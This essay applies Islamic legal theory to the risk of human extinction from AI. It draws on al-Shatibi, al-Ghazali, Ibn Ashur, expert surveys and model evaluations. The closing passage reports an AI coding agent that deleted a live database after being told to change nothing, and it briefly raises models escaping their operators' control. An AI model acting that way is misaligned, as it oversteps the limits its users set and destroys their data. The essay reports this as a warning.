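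The verse compares killing one person to killing all of humanity. If it meant the two were equally bad, extinction would be no worse than a single murder, and the verse couldn't show that extinction is especially bad. The early commentator Mujahid (d. 722) took the comparison to concern punishment, since a murderer already faces Hell and could face nothing worse for killing everybody. On his reading and most others, the comparison works because listeners already regard killing all of humanity as the worst of crimes. So the verse is good evidence that Muslims should think extinction terrible, but it doesn't impose a separate duty to prevent it.

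In *Treatise on Maqasid al-Shariah*, Ibn Ashur defines the protection of life as guarding people from destruction both individually and collectively. He considered retaliation, the jurists' favorite example, the weakest kind of protection because it comes only after a death. He thought prevention mattered most, and gave the example of fighting contagious disease, noting that the caliph Umar kept his men out of Syria when plague broke out there. An epidemic is a better model for extinction than a murder because it threatens everyone at once without anyone intending it, and people have to act before most of the victims fall ill.

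### An argument for a duty to prevent extinction

These materials support an argument that no classical jurist had reason to make:

1. Life is a necessity, and the law protects it from anticipated dangers as well as present ones.
2. The duty to protect life extends to all people together.
3. A technology may endanger all people together.
4. Averting a danger of that kind is a communal duty.
5. So the community must try to avert it, and those able to help are at fault until enough people do.

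The premises are about the law, except for two questions about evidence: whether any technology is that dangerous, and how likely the danger must be before the law requires action.

No jurist denies that life is a necessity, but it isn't an absolute one. The law allows executions and war, and most jurists rank religion above life, which is why they honor martyrs. The higher rank of religion is one more reason to prevent extinction. As al-Shatibi remarks in *al-Muwafaqat* when explaining how existence in this world depends on the five goods, without people subject to the law, there would be nobody to practice the religion. Martyrdom therefore doesn't justify risking everybody's life to protect religion, since a martyr dies so that others can keep the faith, and extinction would leave nobody to keep it.

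A case from al-Ghazali's *al-Mustasfa* gives some classical support to the claim that the duty extends to all people together. An enemy army advances behind a row of Muslim captives. If the defenders hold their fire, the army will overrun the country and kill all the Muslims, including the captives. Al-Ghazali would let the defenders shoot, even though they will kill innocent people, as long as the danger is practically certain and threatens the whole community. He would not let the passengers of a sinking boat throw one man overboard to save the rest, because a boatload is not the whole community. So he thought the survival of a community differs in kind from the survival of many individuals.

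He meant the Muslim community, not humanity. Jurists have also disagreed about whether the law protects people because they are human, or because they are Muslim or have a treaty with Muslims. Neither point matters for extinction, which would kill Muslims along with everyone else, but either could matter for a catastrophe that spared most Muslim countries.

Somebody convinced that AI will kill everyone might cite al-Ghazali's case to justify killing the people who build AI. His demand for near certainty rules that out, because nobody is close to certain about such a prediction. The numbered argument supports taking precautions, which do not require killing anyone.

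The word "together" raises a further difficulty. If it means each person now alive, the premise hardly needs defending, because a duty to protect every person includes a duty not to let them all die at once. But then extinction is bad only as a sum of deaths. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with a war that kills everyone. In a world of eight billion people, the second war would kill 80 million more than the first. If only deaths count, those 80 million make up one percent of the total harm. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between the first war and peace, because 80 million survivors could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time. The protection of life alone doesn't explain why he might be right.

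That leaves the communal duty, which jurists usually illustrate with burying the dead, practicing medicine and defending the frontier. A hadith in al-Bukhari's collection suggests that stopping a shared danger is also a communal duty. In it, passengers on the lower deck of a ship decide to bore a hole in their part of it so that they can draw water without troubling the people above. Everyone will drown unless the people above stop them. The passengers below mean no harm and want something useful, and the same could be true of the developer of a dangerous AI system.

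The people on the upper deck can stop the drilling, but most Muslim governments have no control over the leading AI laboratories. These governments may still have a duty, even though God does not burden anyone beyond their capacity (2:286). Al-Shatibi thought that people who cannot perform a communal duty themselves must get those who can to perform it. In his example, most people are unfit to govern but must still find someone who is fit and put him in charge. By the same reasoning, a government in Rabat or Jakarta could not excuse itself because others build the most powerful systems. It could press for a treaty, pay for safety research, or attach conditions to money it invests in AI companies.

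It is harder to say when the duty would lapse. The duty to bury someone ends once the burial is done, but nobody knows how much safety research is enough. The duty to do that research would probably resemble the duty to defend a frontier, which lasts as long as the danger does.

### Why lineage may be the stronger ground

The fourth objective has two Arabic names with different meanings. The Obeikan textbook distinguishes protecting *nasl*, which is procreation to populate the world, from protecting *nasab*, or lineage. Most discussion of this objective concerns marriage, adultery and parentage, but human extinction would be the complete loss of *nasl*.

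Al-Shatibi's reason for including offspring among the necessities is close to an argument against extinction. In the passage about people subject to the law, he adds that without offspring, human existence would not ordinarily continue. The word "ordinarily" allows for miracles. Elsewhere in *al-Muwafaqat*, he gives marriage as an example of an act that is optional for each person but required of people as a whole. He says God's purposes in marriage include increasing offspring and keeping the human species in existence. A man does nothing wrong by staying single, but those purposes would fail if everybody did so. Some Shafi'i jurists even called marriage a communal duty and said the authorities could compel the people of a region if they all refused to marry.

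Ibn Ashur complained that earlier scholars had listed the protection of lineage as an objective without explaining it. If it means keeping procreation from stopping, he thought it was clearly a necessity, equal to the protection of life, because otherwise the species would dwindle away. If it means knowing who fathered whom, he doubted that it was a necessity, because a community needs people to exist and to live in an orderly way but has no vital need to know that Zayd is the son of Amr. The meaning that bears on extinction therefore has the better claim to the highest rank. Ibn Ashur went on to develop the objective into the protection of the family as a system.

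Lineage also explains Parfit's comparison. The smaller war damages lineage but leaves survivors who can have children, while the last one percent of deaths in the larger war destroys it. Lineage also covers some ways for humanity to end without any killing. If people came to prefer artificial companions to spouses, had no children, and died contentedly of old age, nobody would have broken the ban on killing, but the purpose al-Shatibi found in marriage would have failed completely.

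Al-Shatibi made these remarks to explain why offspring belong on the list and how the obligation to marry works. He was not thinking of an event that might kill everyone, and the punishments jurists attach to this objective are for adultery. But if one purpose of the law is to keep the species in existence, then anyone who knowingly endangers the species acts against that purpose.

### People who do not yet exist

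One can hold that the human species should continue without holding that people who do not yet exist have a right to be born. Al-Ghazali rejected such a right when he discussed contraception. He permitted withdrawal, and distinguished it from abortion and infanticide because those harm a being that already exists. If he is right, a couple who stop at three children do not wrong the fourth child they could have had.

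In *Obligations to Future Generations*, a 2012 paper from the Tabah Foundation in Abu Dhabi, Musa Furber observes that an earlier generation's actions can determine whether later ones exist. He thinks sharia already contains the fundamentals for dealing with this, but that specialists have not developed them enough to guide Muslims or to compete with Western work on the subject.

Some Muslims have tried to fill the gap with longtermism, the view that people in the distant future matter morally as much as people alive today. They point out that Umar refused to divide conquered land among his soldiers because later generations would have had no share. This is good evidence that he cared about those generations, but he was deciding how to share land with people he expected to exist. It doesn't show that he would have seen it as a loss if they never existed. Many philosophers accept that we should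 care about people who will exist but deny that it is a loss if future people never exist. Only such a loss would explain why an empty future would be bad.

A more useful one of their examples is a hadith in which an angel offered to use two mountains to crush the people who had rejected the Prophet. He declined because he hoped that God would give them descendants who would worship Him alone. People who did not yet exist were therefore a reason to let a population survive, but the reason depended on their worship. In the Qur'an, by contrast, Noah asks God to leave no unbeliever alive on the earth, because they would lead others astray and have only wicked and unbelieving children (71:26–27). In both stories it matters what the future people would be like, whereas some longtermists treat a larger future population as good regardless.

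Jurists can avoid this difficulty by treating the duty as owed to God. The philosopher Hans Jonas asked why people should have moral obligations to future generations. *Modern Technology, Preventive Ethics, and the Human Condition* argues in response that a human being is God's vicegerent on earth (2:30), a trustee of nature and not its master. A trustee answers to the owner, so if God put people on the earth to inhabit and improve it, anyone who causes human extinction has failed God, whether or not there is an unborn person to complain.

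Al-Shatibi says that people must protect their offspring so that someone will inhabit the world after them, and so that parentage stays clear, since parents are kinder to children they know to be their own. He therefore calls for protecting both the continuation of humanity and the family, without giving the unborn any rights.

### Whether humanity can end early

Many Muslims would say that there can be no duty to prevent human extinction, because it can't happen before the signs of the Hour, the end of the world. God alone knows when the Hour will come (Quran 7:187), but the Prophet described the signs that will precede it. In a hadith in Sahih Muslim, they include the Antichrist, the descent of Jesus, and the sun rising in the west. Living people witness these events, so humanity must last until they happen. In another hadith in the same collection, God promises the Prophet that He will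 not destroy the Muslim community through a general famine or let an outside enemy wipe it out.

A believer who accepts this argument could be sure that someone will survive and still fear a disaster that kills nearly everyone. The 80 million survivors of Parfit's smaller war could witness every one of the signs, and so could people living under a tyranny that no one could escape. The promise about enemies is also limited, since the hadith goes on to say that it holds until Muslims destroy one another.

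Muslims also believe that God has fixed the time of each person's death (3:145), yet jurists require a starving man to eat. By the same reasoning, a fixed end of the world hardly cancels the duty to protect humanity until then.

Umar gave the best-known statement of the reply during the plague in Syria. When he decided to turn back, his commander Abu Ubayda asked whether he was fleeing from God's decree. Umar said he was fleeing from God's decree to God's decree. If a man brought his camels to a valley with one green side and one barren side, he asked, wouldn't he be grazing them by God's decree whichever side he chose? A person's precautions are part of what God decrees, so the decree is no reason to skip them.

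In the Qur'an, Joseph learned from the king's dream that seven years of plenty would be followed by seven of famine, and he had the Egyptians store their grain (12:47–49). He could not prevent the famine, but he could reduce the number of people it killed. A hadith in Ahmad ibn Hanbal's collection applies the same attitude to the end of the world. Someone holding a palm shoot when the Hour arrives should plant it if he can.

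A Muslim who believes in the signs, and so is certain that Jesus has yet to return, has grounds for thinking humanity can't go extinct before then. They may prefer to spend money on preventing catastrophes that would leave survivors. But much of the work would be the same, because the same precautions against an engineered disease or an uncontrolled AI system would help whether the threat could kill everyone or only most people.

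### The environmental precedent

Muslim scholars have already extended the objectives to environmental damage, a danger that is collective and lasts for generations. *Sharia-set as a Framework for Addressing Contemporary Environmental Challenges* (Al-Qaradaghi, Gottwald and Schatzschneider, 2017) collects papers from a seminar that CILE held in Doha in January 2014. In his paper on the objectives, Ali al-Qaradaghi, a jurist at Qatar University, counts 390 mentions of the earth in the Qur'an. He cites the verse in which God entrusts people with developing the earth (11:61) and several that forbid spoiling it.

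One of these verses describes a tyrant who sets out to destroy "the crops and the cattle" (2:205). The word translated here as "cattle" is *nasl*, the jurists' term for offspring, which other translators render as "progeny". So the Qur'an condemns the destruction of *nasl* as a kind of corruption on earth, in a verse unrelated to adultery. Al-Qaradaghi applies the verse to crops and soil, but a jurist worried about extinction could use it too.

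Other writers have made the extension in ways that would suit AI. IslamOnline's *Environmental Protection in Islam* (2026) divides the duty into developing natural resources and preventing harm to them, which matches al-Shatibi's two sides of protection. *Islamic Law Objectives (Maqāṣid) and the International Declaration for the Protection* describes the environment as the common factor that binds all peoples, so it does not limit the community at risk to Muslims. Llewellyn argues that people in a hurry to extract what they want from nature have reduced the earth's capacity to support life, and that environmental law is the means of restraining their hands. The phrase recalls the hadith of the ship, in which the other passengers survive by restraining the hands of those trying to drill through the hull.

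A few of these works mention human survival. Akter (2024), in *Sustainable Natural Resource Management for Future Generations*, says that climate change, pollution and other crises together threaten human existence. *Al Mizan*, a Muslim covenant for the earth, calls the world "degraded, corrupted, and dangerously unstable". But most of the practical advice in this literature concerns water, trees and waste, and a society could follow all of it without considering how to prevent extinction.

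The environmental precedent shows that Muslim scholars can apply the objectives to a danger without an old ruling on it. They have also been willing to restrict useful activities that unintentionally cause harm, largely to people born later. The precedent is weaker support for action on AI in two ways. Scientists have measured the warming of the climate and the loss of species, while no one has observed an extinction caused by AI. Courts can also often remedy environmental harm, for example by fining a factory owner who poisons a river and ordering a cleanup, but no court would remain after human extinction. This makes early action more important, and it also means that jurists can never wait for the kind of evidence they have about river pollution.

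### Muslim writers on superintelligence

Muslims who discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, seldom use the protection of life or lineage. Noordin and Zailan (2025), information systems scholars at the International Islamic University Malaysia, come close in *AI from an Islamic Perspective*. They report warnings about existential risk from Stephen Hawking, Geoffrey Hinton and Elon Musk, and say these "resonate with Islamic teachings" on accountability, justice and the safeguarding of humanity. That is fair, but they don't work out what duty follows or who has it. Their support for the idea that AI should be pure and safe is a speculative reading of two Arabic letters at the start of a chapter of the Qur'an. They concede that many commentators think only God knows what the letters mean.

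Assahifa's *Is Artificial Intelligence Haram* gives a much more alarmed account. In it, a Moroccan-American professor emeritus at the University of New England writes that engineers designed AI to replace the descendants of Adam with an immortal species. He draws on the historian David Noble, who traced modern technology to a medieval Christian hope of recovering the perfection Adam lost. The professor argues that God chose to make humans out of clay and appoint them His deputies, so trying to make them redundant is a grave form of disbelief. He compares the new beings to Satan, who refused to bow to Adam, and calls on Muslim scholars to give their opinions.

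His evidence for the plan is mostly quotations. Musk, for example, has compared humanity to a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence, the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a bigger one. Such remarks show that some influential people expect humans to be superseded, but not that engineers in general want it. That distinction matters because his charge of disbelief depends on intention. If a company destroyed humanity by accident while trying to cure cancer, his argument would not apply, but the argument from life and lineage would. Unlike the ban on killing, however, his argument gives a reason to reject a replacement that people accepted willingly.

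*Answering Divine Love* (2023) takes superintelligence just as seriously but is less hostile to it. In the Qur'an, the angels ask God why He would create human beings when He already has perfect worshippers. Older Sunni commentators pointed to people's stewardship of the earth and their ability to reproduce knowledge, as Adam did when he repeated the names God had taught him (2:31–33). The paper expects superintelligence to take away both distinctions. Drawing on the mystic Ibn al-Arabi (d. 1240), it says that what sets humans apart is their fragility and their capacity to respond to God's love. It allows that a superintelligence already responds in part, and might one day respond as fully as people can.

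Al-Shatibi thought that religion would end with humanity because no one would be left to practice it. If machines could worship, religion might continue without people, and a jurist who opposed replacing humans would have to rely on the objectives of protecting life and lineage instead.

Yaqub Chaudhary, a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre, thinks talk of superintelligence is part of the problem. *The Future and the Artificial* (Chaudhary, 2024) describes AI as a "metaphysical research programme" that restates religious promises in scientific language, up to a cosmos filled with computational life. He compares AI's builders to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who upheld a tyrant's power by making staffs and ropes look like living snakes. He says the builders also hide what produces their effect, which is vast computing infrastructure and the labor of poorly visible workers around the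 world. He also compares AI models to the golden calf, because al-Samiri persuaded the Israelites to melt down their valuables to make an idol that seemed to low like a real calf, and AI companies now melt down humanity's writing and art to make models that seem to speak.

Chaudhary says that his concern about AI's spread through society does not depend on whether the systems keep improving. They have improved a great deal since he wrote, which makes his comparison with a conjuring trick harder to defend. The comparison also has little bearing on whether AI is dangerous. A machine with no understanding or life of its own could still help someone make a weapon or pursue a harmful goal, just as a virus kills without understanding anything. Even if Chaudhary is right about machine minds, the premise about what technology may do is still open, and the premises about the law are unaffected.

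He wants people to remain free to refuse AI, as individuals and as communities, without any disadvantage. The Future of Life Institute, which published his essay, makes a related demand in its 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories, who include faith leaders, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement mentions possible human extinction among its concerns, but its argument is secular, so a Muslim can sign it without taking any position on Islamic law.

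Chaudhary's right to refuse would protect people from extinction only if it gave those who refuse some power over those who want to go ahead. A family can refuse to use a chatbot, and a country can keep AI out of its schools, but neither can opt out of a disaster that kills everyone.

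## How Islamic law weighs an uncertain catastrophe

A jurist may accept that preventing human extinction is a communal duty and still conclude that nobody has to do anything about AI, because jurists normally act on what is probable. Many people who worry about extinction claim only that AI might cause it, and that the harm would be so great that even a small chance matters. Whether this reasoning is valid in Islamic law depends on how the law treats unlikely dangers. Classical jurists discussed such dangers in cases involving lying witnesses, open wells and invading armies.

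### The grades of likelihood

Legal theorists grade a belief by how probable it is compared with its opposite. Certainty (*yaqin*) leaves no room for the opposite. Someone who finds one of two possibilities more probable has a likelihood (*zann*), and if the evidence strongly favors it, a preponderant likelihood (*ghalabat al-zann*). Doubt (*shakk*) is an even balance between the two. The less probable possibility is mere imagining (*wahm*). The jurists did not attach numbers to these grades, but by their definitions doubt is 50 percent and imagining is anything below that.

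| Grade | What it normally permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Action, and also belief in matters of creed | Someone who knows that he has washed may pray |
| Preponderant likelihood | Action in most practical matters | A judge rules on the word of two upright witnesses |
| Doubt | No change from what was certain before | Someone who washed, and cannot tell whether he has since broken his ablution, may still pray |
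| Imagining | Nothing | A court divides a dead man's estate among his known creditors without waiting for others who might exist |

Most Malikis tell someone who doubts whether their ablution is still valid to repeat it, so even an ordinary doubt can be a reason for caution in one school and not in another.

Courts could hardly settle anything if they waited for certainty. In a chapter of *al-Mustasfa* that Ebrahim Moosa translated for *Islamic Legal Thought* (Arabi, Powers and Spectorsky, 2013), al-Ghazali says that revelation compels judges to accept the dominant probability even though the witnesses may be lying. Fakhr al-Din al-Razi made the point more generally in *al-Mahsul*, his book on legal theory. He imagined a critic asking how fiqh can be knowledge when so much of it rests on likelihood, and replied that once a jurist finds it more likely than not that a new case shares the basis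 of an old ruling, he knows for certain that he must act on that finding. A duty can therefore be certain when the facts behind it are only probable. By the same reasoning, a government could be sure that it must take precautions against AI without being sure that AI is dangerous, but it would have to think the danger more likely than not.

Classical jurists were also wary of giving up benefits for fear of unlikely accidents. Ibn Abd al-Salam pointed out that merchants travel and farmers sow because they expect to succeed, and he held that people should not abandon such benefits just because that expectation is occasionally wrong. In the chapter that Moosa translated, al-Ghazali argues with people who refuse to investigate religious questions for fear of error. He compares them to a man who starves because he might choke on his food, and to one who becomes poor by giving up trade and farming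 because a thunderbolt might make him poor.

These passages give opponents of AI restrictions only limited support. In al-Ghazali's examples, the precaution brings on a disaster at least as bad as the one the man fears. The examples don't count against milder precautions, such as chewing carefully. Giving up AI altogether might resemble starving for fear of choking, if AI would save enough lives, but testing a model before releasing it does not.

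The rule about creditors is also a poor guide to the risk of extinction. The court has no evidence that other creditors exist, and if one appears later, he can claim his share from the rest. An engineer who inspects a dam and finds a 1 percent chance that it will burst this year has evidence, and the people downstream could not undo the flood. The word *wahm* covers both the unsupported guess and the well-supported small risk. A jurist who ignores both because they fall below 50 percent is relying on the definition without giving a reason to treat them alike.

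### Blocking the means

Blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i*) is the principle of forbidding a lawful act because it leads to harm. The usual proof text is Quran 6:108, which forbids Muslims from insulting other people's idols in case the idolaters insult God in return. Nearly every act could lead to some harm, so jurists needed a limit. Al-Shatibi set one by grading acts according to how often they lead to unintended harm.

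Al-Shatibi graded acts by how likely they are to cause harm. Harm is practically certain if a man digs a well just inside a dark doorway, where anyone who comes in will fall into it. He must not dig there, and he is liable if he does. Harm is rare if he digs where hardly anyone walks, or eats food that seldom makes anybody ill, and these acts remain lawful. There are two grades in between. Harm is predominant when someone sells weapons to an enemy at war or grapes to a winemaker, and al-Shatibi treated this like certainty because likelihood is enough in practical matters. In the other grade, harm is frequent but doesn't follow in most cases.

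His example of frequent harm is a pair of sales. A man sells a horse for ten dinars due in a month, then immediately buys it back for five dinars in cash. He has his horse back, and the other man has five dinars today and owes ten next month. Together, the two sales amount to a loan at 100 percent interest, which would be usury. But some people who make such sales have honest reasons. Al-Shafi'i allowed them because each sale is valid and there are no grounds to think it likely, let alone certain, that a given pair of traders means to evade the law. Malik and Ahmad ibn Hanbal forbade them because so many traders do. The Hanafis also reject this transaction, but mainly because the seller profits from the goods before he has been paid for them.

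Al-Shatibi, himself a Maliki, defended the stricter view by arguing that the law is built on caution and guards against whatever might lead to harm. He noted, for example, that it forbids a man and an unrelated woman to be alone together, although many such meetings end innocently. Ibn Hazm (d. 1064), a literalist, rejected the whole method because he thought it judged people on suspicion. He said that if fear of a later sin were enough to forbid an act, Muslims would have to cut down their vines in case somebody made wine.

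The schools also differ about harm that comes about through another person's choice. Abu Hanifa allowed a farmer to sell grape juice to a winemaker, because the sin lies in what the buyer later does with it. A company that sold a model to someone who then used it to design a pathogen could try this argument. The argument would not help a company whose system caused a disaster by itself, because there would be no later human sinner to blame.

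Al-Shatibi's scale doesn't fit extinction well, since it measures how often an act leads to harm, and AI has never caused extinction. If a jurist uses an estimated probability instead, a 1 percent chance counts as a rare harm, and the act stays lawful. But al-Shatibi ignored rare harms because no benefit in ordinary life is completely free of harm, so he judged an act by whether benefit or harm predominates. That reasoning works for a well that might injure one passer-by, but it doesn't obviously extend to a harm so large that it could outweigh the benefit even when it is rare.

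The verdict also depends on whether the jurist judges each AI model separately or the whole series together. If each new model carried an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 69 of them would be 0.99 to the 69th power, or just under 50 percent. A jurist would allow each model if judging it alone, as a rare danger, but would forbid the whole series because it would probably end in catastrophe. Al-Juwayni ranks trade as a need for one person but a necessity for the community. The same reasoning favors judging the series, since the community bears the total risk.

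### The captives and the ship

Al-Ghazali's case of the captives comes closest in classical law to a discussion of extinction. The defenders of a Muslim country must either shoot through a row of Muslim captives or let an invading army kill everyone, including the captives. *Al-Ghazālī's Theory of Munasaba* (Qomariyah, 1994) places the case within al-Ghazali's theory of interests that no specific text supports. In *al-Mustasfa*, al-Ghazali admits that the law has no precedent for killing a Muslim who has done nothing wrong. But he says the law's aim is clearly to reduce killing where it cannot be prevented, which jurists know from countless rulings taken together. He lets the defenders shoot because the interest they protect is necessary (it belongs to the highest of the three ranks of interests), certain, and universal (it concerns the whole community).

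The cases al-Ghazali rejects show what he meant. If an enemy inside a fortress shelters behind a Muslim, the attackers may not shoot, because they can do without the fortress and are not sure of taking it. He rejects sacrificing a passenger on the sinking ship because the people aboard are not the whole community, and because the victim could only be chosen by drawing lots, which has no basis in the law for this purpose. He says the same of starving travelers who want to eat one of their group. As Qomariyah observes, al-Ghazali gives no weight to numbers as such, so killing one person to save a hundred is no better supported than killing one to save two.

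Extinction meets the condition of universality better than al-Ghazali's own example of a conquering army, which would probably have left many Muslims alive in other countries. Few dangers threaten the whole world, since an earthquake or even a world war kills a limited number of people. Elsewhere in *al-Mustasfa*, al-Ghazali treats the ruin of the world as a decisive objection. In the passage on religious authority, he argues that the law cannot require every layperson to become a jurist, because farming and procreation would stop and the world would be ruined.

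Certainty is much harder to establish. Al-Ghazali required certainty about the remedy as well as the danger, as his fortress case shows, because the attackers could not be sure that shooting would bring victory. Nobody is certain that AI will cause extinction or that a given restriction would prevent it. If one country banned the most powerful models, companies in another might build them a year later.

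Later in the same discussion, al-Ghazali loosens the condition slightly and accepts a likelihood close to certainty if the danger is universal and grave, because individuals then count for little beside it. He therefore let the severity of a danger lower the standard of proof, but nowhere near as low as 1 percent. Ibn al-Subki thought al-Ghazali required the three conditions only for being certain about such a ruling, not for accepting one. On that reading, an interest that is necessary and universal but uncertain might still support a ruling, though other jurists could reasonably dispute it. Al-Najran explains in *The condition of interest between amplitude and narrowness* that scholars gave these conditions so much attention because they determine how jurists apply an interest that has no text of its own and how far its effects reach.

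### Restrictions that break no prohibition

Al-Ghazali demanded near certainty because the defenders were about to kill innocent people, which the law explicitly forbids. If the standard of proof depends on how much harm the remedy does, the three conditions don't apply to a regulator who makes a company test its model, or apply much more weakly, because the test kills nobody.

Another case in *al-Mustasfa* supports this. A ruler's treasury is empty, and his soldiers will soon have to leave their posts to earn a living. If people fear that unbelievers will invade or that troublemakers will revolt, al-Ghazali lets the ruler tax the rich as much as is needed to keep the army together. He doesn't require certainty that either will happen. He argues that when two harms conflict, the law's purpose is to avert the worse one, and that what each rich man pays is small compared with what he would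 risk if the country had no defenders. He still protects property by refusing the tax as long as the soldiers have plenty of money.

The jurist can therefore require stronger evidence for more drastic remedies. Requiring companies to report dangerous test results burdens them very little, so a modest but well-founded fear should be enough. A tax on AI companies to pay for safety research is close to al-Ghazali's own case. A ban on training larger models would need stronger evidence, because it could cost a great deal of money and delay useful medicines. Bombing a data center with people inside would be like the case of the captives and would need near certainty.

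The Prophet's instructions about plague suggest the same conclusion. According to a well-known hadith, people should not enter a land where plague has broken out, and those already there should not leave to escape it. This severely restricts people's normal freedom to travel, and it applies without anyone having to show that a particular traveler is probably infected. Most people who left would presumably not have been carrying the disease. Commentators also gave other reasons for it, such as the duty to look after the sick, so the rule doesn't prove that a small chance of spreading the disease was the reason.

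A company could answer with another of al-Ghazali's rulings, which Qomariyah also describes. He would not let officials beat a suspected thief to make him reveal stolen goods, because the injury is certain and the suspect may be innocent. The company might say that restricting a model that is probably harmless also punishes the innocent. That objection would be fair against seizing the company or jailing its staff, but it is weak against tests, because having to prove that a product is safe is not a punishment.

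The three conditions could also be used against the developer. In al-Ghazali's cases, the person who needs a special justification is the one who would kill innocent people for a benefit. A company that exposes everybody to a chance of death without asking them looks more like that person than the regulator does. If it does so to save some limited group, it resembles the passengers on the ship. The comparison does not extend to every risk, since jurists do not regard drivers as killers for exposing strangers to a small chance of death, but drivers do not risk killing everyone as the company does.

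### A 1 percent chance of killing everyone

Suppose a new AI system is sure to save 1 million lives, perhaps by designing a vaccine, but has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. The expected death toll is 1 percent of 8 billion, or 80 million, which is eighty times the number of lives saved.

A jurist who acts only on preponderant likelihood would class the 1 percent chance as imagining and leave it out. The jurist would then allow the system, because its benefit is certain and no harm remains to weigh against it. This rule has good support in al-Razi's principle, the practice of the courts, and al-Shatibi's treatment of rare harms. But it would also allow the system if the chance of extinction were 40 percent, when the expected deaths are 3.2 billion. It is hard to believe that a law meant to protect life requires anyone to ignore a risk that large.

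A jurist who weighs severity as well would multiply the size of each outcome by its probability and compare the results. The system is acceptable only if the chance of extinction is below 1 million divided by 8 billion, which is 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percent. The jurist would forbid it at 1 percent. No classical text contains this multiplication, but several support taking severity into account. The verse on wine compares the size of a sin with the size of a benefit (2:219). Al-Ghazali's argument for the tax compares a small certain loss with a large uncertain one. Ibn al-Subki wrote that caution means treating what does not exist as though it did, and what is imagined as though it were established. He had ordinary legal questions in mind, but his principle contradicts the idea that what is imagined never counts.

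| Rule | Chance of extinction at which it forbids the system | Verdict at 1 percent | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near certainty | Close to 100 percent | Allow | The captives |
| Preponderant likelihood | Above 50 percent | Allow | Witnesses in court, rare harms |
| Frequent harm, as Malik judged it | Some way below 50 percent | Probably allow | The sale and repurchase of the horse |
| Likelihood and severity together | Above 0.0125 percent | Forbid | The tax, the verse on wine |

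The threshold and the multiplication disagree about every probability between 0.0125 and 50 percent, which includes most serious estimates of the danger from AI.

Multiplication has its own problem, because anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can make even a tiny chance of it decisive. If the jurist also counts a trillion descendants who would never be born, the highest acceptable risk falls to about one in a million, and a critic could make up a chance of that size for almost any machine. Following the classical suspicion of imagining, a jurist can require evidence for a danger before weighing it, and then weigh it by its severity even if it is unlikely. Al-Ghazali quotes the verse that tells people not to occupy themselves with what they have no knowledge of (17:36). The engineer's estimate for the dam would meet the requirement for evidence, unlike a number invented to win an argument.

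This combined rule seems the best available, though it goes beyond anything a classical jurist wrote. Under it, jurists can still dismiss merely imagined dangers, because people can imagine anything, without dismissing every danger whose probability is below 50 percent. Some cases remain hard, because evidence comes in degrees and jurists would disagree about how much is enough.

Al-Ghazali would probably have objected instead that the arithmetic treats a 1 percent chance of killing everyone as equal to the certain death of 80 million people. On his account, those 80 million, like the passengers in his boat example, are only part of humanity. If universal destruction is different in kind, the calculation understates how bad the risk is. The objective of protecting lineage supports the same conclusion, since 80 million deaths would leave billions of people who could have children.

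### Two statements that pull apart

The method of balancing that AbuTaleb and colleagues set out for the Yaqeen Institute can support both verdicts. They write in their condition on priorities that "definite harms take precedence over speculative benefits", and in their condition on consequences that Islamic law may restrict an application that could lead to greater harms "even if those harms are not immediate or certain".

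These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because the first compares a definite harm with a speculative benefit, while the system in the example has a definite benefit and a speculative harm. But the first statement's heading, "Certainty vs. probability", suggests a general rule that what is certain comes before what is only probable. Under that rule, the million lives come first and the system goes ahead, whereas the second statement would let a jurist stop it.

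A jurist could reconcile them through the maxim that preventing harm comes before securing benefit, by counting uncertain harms but not uncertain benefits. This rule would be consistent but bad for medicine. A hospital could never try a promising treatment with a small chance of serious side effects, because it could not weigh the possible benefit against them.

AbuTaleb and colleagues come closer to a workable answer at the end of their paper, where they call restraint a necessity if a harm is "credible and far-reaching". Credibility is a matter of evidence, and reach is part of severity, so this is roughly the combined rule. They also hold developers responsible for foreseeable harm, which fits the rule because a harm can be foreseeable without being likely, such as a fall from a balcony with no railing. They say that restraint outweighs any *speculative* benefit, but they don't say what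 happens when the benefit is certain, as it is in the example. Their own test case, whether a chatbot should issue fatwas, gives little help because no lives depend on it.

A jurist who wanted to follow them would do best to treat "definite" and "speculative" as the ends of a scale, because otherwise too much depends on which word applies. A vaccine with a 95 percent chance of working is not quite a definite benefit, but it would be odd to class it with one that has only been designed on a computer.

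### Estimating the danger from AI

A jurist cannot reach a verdict under any rule for weighing the danger until someone estimates it. AbuTaleb and colleagues make knowledge of the actual circumstances one of their five conditions. For most medical or financial questions, a jurist can meet this condition by asking experts, who largely agree, but experts disagree about the risk of extinction from AI.

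In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Both sets of figures predate the newest systems, and no one has a record of predicting extinctions.

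All these estimates are below 50 percent, so under a strict threshold the law requires nothing. They are also far above 1 in 8,000, but that limit is based on the benefits of one vaccine and shouldn't be applied to estimates for AI as a whole. If AI as a whole were sure to save 100 million lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 1.25 percent. A jurist who weighs severity would then have to decide whom to believe, because the superforecasters' figure is low enough to justify going ahead and the researchers' figures are high enough to justify stopping.

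Muslim scholars who write about AI also disagree about its risks. Abdelnour reports that Shoaib Malik treats them as "intellectual provocations rather than existential dangers". But Malik writes mainly about how AI might affect Islamic scholarship. A jurist who needs to know whether a model could escape its operators' control should ask people who test models.

Testers may not be certain either. An outside reviewer might agree with a company that its models pose little risk, but mainly because the models cannot yet do much. The same reviewer might doubt that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk.

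In classical terms, METR found it likely, but far from certain, that the models were safe. A court would accept that standard of evidence for an ordinary debt. It is less reassuring when the danger is to everyone, and al-Shatibi's remarks on caution suggest that a jurist should want stronger evidence.

AI systems also sometimes do serious things that nobody authorized. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin reported that the software company Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs programs by itself, had deleted a live database although he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive confirmed it. Losing a database is very far from extinction and does not show how likely extinction is, but the incident does show that an AI system has already acted outside its limits.

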